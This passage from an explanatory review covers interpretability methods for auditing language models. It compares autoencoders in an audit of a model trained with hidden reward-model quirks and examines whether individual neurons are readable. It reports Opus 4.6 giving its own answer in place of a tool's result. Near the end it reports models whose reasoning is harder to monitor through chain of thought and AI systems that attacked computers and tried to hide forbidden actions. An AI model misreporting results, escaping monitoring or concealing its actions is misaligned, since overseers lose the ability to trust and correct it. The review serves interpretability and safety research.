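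The sparse autoencoder had latents for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general. The natural language autoencoder's explanations described the quirks as known biases of reward models and sometimes named the Oxford study, but the natural language autoencoder did not help agents find more quirks.

The comparison was not quite even, because the verbalizer began as a copy of the model under audit and so had already been trained on the made-up documents, while the sparse autoencoder was trained from scratch. An auditor of a real model could use the same advantage, so it is a fair reason to prefer the method, but the result is weaker evidence of which method reads activations better. The result also depends on the layer, since natural language autoencoders no longer mentioned reward models two-thirds of the way through the model. Agents limited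 to the first-stage text often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. With all the training data they did worse, because they searched mostly in the later stages, where they expected to find the cause.

The method also produces false claims. One description of a text on Korean history wrongly stated that the text mentioned a particular royal chronicle. Descriptions were more often right about general themes than about names and quotations, and claims that recurred over neighbouring tokens were more often true. The rate of false claims hardly changed during training. The team can check claims about the text, but claims about a model's unstated beliefs matter most to an auditor and are the hardest to check. A sparse autoencoder applies only simple operations to the activation, so it is less able to add false information. In one case, Opus 4.6 had reported its own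 answer to a sum instead of the one a tool returned, and the team used latents to check what the descriptions had suggested.

Another drawback is the amount of compute required. On Gemma 3 27B, the main training stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 graphics cards, or 576 card-hours, whereas Cunningham and colleagues needed one hour on a single cheaper card to train an autoencoder in 2023. Reading activations also takes a lot of compute, since describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation at 500 tokens per activation means generating 5 million tokens. Anthropic released trained versions for open models, and Neuronpedia built a page where anyone can try them, so newcomers again depend on what a laboratory gives away.

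### Back to the neurons

Natural language autoencoders are still based on the assumption that an activation needs translating. In his autumn 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata questioned whether neurons were ever unreadable. Cammarata works at Goodfire and earlier started the OpenAI project that introduced automated interpretability scores. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

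Superposition had been the main reason for training dictionaries, and Cammarata argues that he and others misread the evidence for it. He and Chris Olah found the famous early example in 2019 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. A car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons, as though the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons. He never saw a second example and knows of no published one.

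He also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary changes to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the retrained version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions stood for broader concepts, so one neuron covered many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each. If superposition were the explanation, the small versions should have packed unrelated things together.

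For language models, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, that:

- roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job;
- about 7% have two related jobs;
- 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron, and in these models the two sides can have different effects. In 2023, by contrast, the median neuron Bricken and colleagues tested had scored 0 out of 14, and Cammarata's own OpenAI project had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure.

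He explains most of the remaining mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows offshoots during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call it polysemantic. Poor tools created other mixtures. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated jobs when viewed with a tool that looked only at the preceding text. He then noticed that it often fired when the next word was "boat".

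On 10 November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a judge model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, with 95% accuracy when the comparison was random text. Replacing neurons' strong activations with values simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neurons off.

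Two weeks later, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar view with a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Jasmine Shone did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program. Earlier researchers had mostly asked what makes a neuron fire, while she and Lisa Dunlap asked what it adds to the residual stream, which is its activation multiplied by one fixed direction. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist, the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by what activates it, this neuron looks like a random mixture. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at the same time about 1% of the time or less.

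They read the directions with the J-lens, an Anthropic tool that estimates which concepts an activation represents from its average effect on what the model does later. In October, Anthropic reported that very noisy estimates from some positions in the text corrupt the average, and published a corrected version of the tool.

Neurons give practical results similar to those of sparse autoencoders. In *Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that single neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples, and that they steer a model about as well as trained methods. Neurons come with the model, so a newcomer who gets a similar result from them doesn't need to train a dictionary.

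### How far the case for neurons goes

Cammarata raises some of the main objections to his own figure. The share of single-purpose neurons depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single thing. He puts the share that are not arbitrary mixtures nearer 97% in the sets he examined more closely, where he counted only strong activations, but those samples were small. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

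The main weakness is the emphasis on strong activations, which Adam Jermyn avoided in 2023 by rating neurons over their whole range. Goodfire responds that the model barely uses the weak activations. It is debatable whether a 2.9% rise in loss is small enough to support that, since OpenAI's test of its GPT-4 autoencoder showed that a small change in loss can be equivalent to a large cut in training compute.

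Descriptions are also easy to pass when tested against random text, as they were for latents. And recursive generalization needs a limit, because almost any two concepts are linked by some chain of associations, and a determined reader will usually find one. The 1% figure is less exposed to this problem because it concerns what a neuron adds, but it sets a lower standard, since a neuron that fires on two unrelated subjects passes if it adds the same thing on both.

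The forum writer testingthewaters (2026) argued in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the value of interpretability results depends on the choice of test text, because interpretability matters most when a model meets something unusual. The writer called for trials on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, and noted that nobody outside the companies can check whether the findings hold for their private models. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the outcome. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

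Some researchers still defend the idea of hidden directions that dictionaries are meant to find. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that an activation is a sum of a few directions from a large fixed set. They prove that, under certain conditions, any smaller dictionary that still describes everything exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many directions for one input. They also prove that an autoencoder too small to hold all the directions should approximately recover the most common ones, if its sparsity suits the data. In their example, someone who often sees a tree beside a pavement could coin a word for the pair, but would then need a second word meaning "without the pavement" to describe a tree in a field. Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" work better because the tree in the field then needs only one word.

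The theory yields predictions, which Peng and colleagues tested on two text-embedding models with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Latents in a small dictionary reappear in every larger one | about 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in all five larger sizes |
| Dictionaries trained on different text share latents | 26% to 59% shared, against 0% to 15% for principal components |
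| General concepts that split in larger dictionaries return in still larger ones | in three hierarchies, such as geography, both general and specific concepts were easiest to find at the two largest sizes |

This is the best reply so far to the finding that dictionaries of different sizes learn different latents, and it suggests that feature splitting may be temporary. It does not establish that the shared latents are the units the model itself uses, because regularities in the text could produce the same overlap, as they produced readable latents in random networks.

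It also contradicts the work on neurons less directly than it might seem. An embedding is a summary made of a few thousand numbers and has no neurons of the kind that Cammarata studies. In a transformer, the neurons across all layers far outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream, so the directions they write must overlap there even if every neuron has a single function. Such neurons would remove the need for a dictionary of MLP activations, as in *Towards Monosemanticity*, but would not by themselves make a residual stream readable. Most later dictionaries, including Bloom's and the one for Claude 3 Sonnet, described residual streams.

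### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026, about a year after Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme began. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had historically been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Scaling Monosemanticity* were part of that earlier work. Over the preceding year the team had moved substantially towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while keeping some basic science on how models think and how their training generalises.

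Lindsey's reason is that new models are becoming harder to monitor by reading what they write, including their chain of thought, which is how developers have mostly watched for trouble. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team therefore wants tools that read activations directly, to catch misbehaviour that a model does not put into words.

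The other reason is the need to investigate incidents. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators then have to work out what the model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its circumstances or training led to the action. Lindsey's team has recently spent much of its effort on these investigations, including one into recent cybersecurity incidents and one into a cyber-testing incident involving the UK's AI Security Institute.
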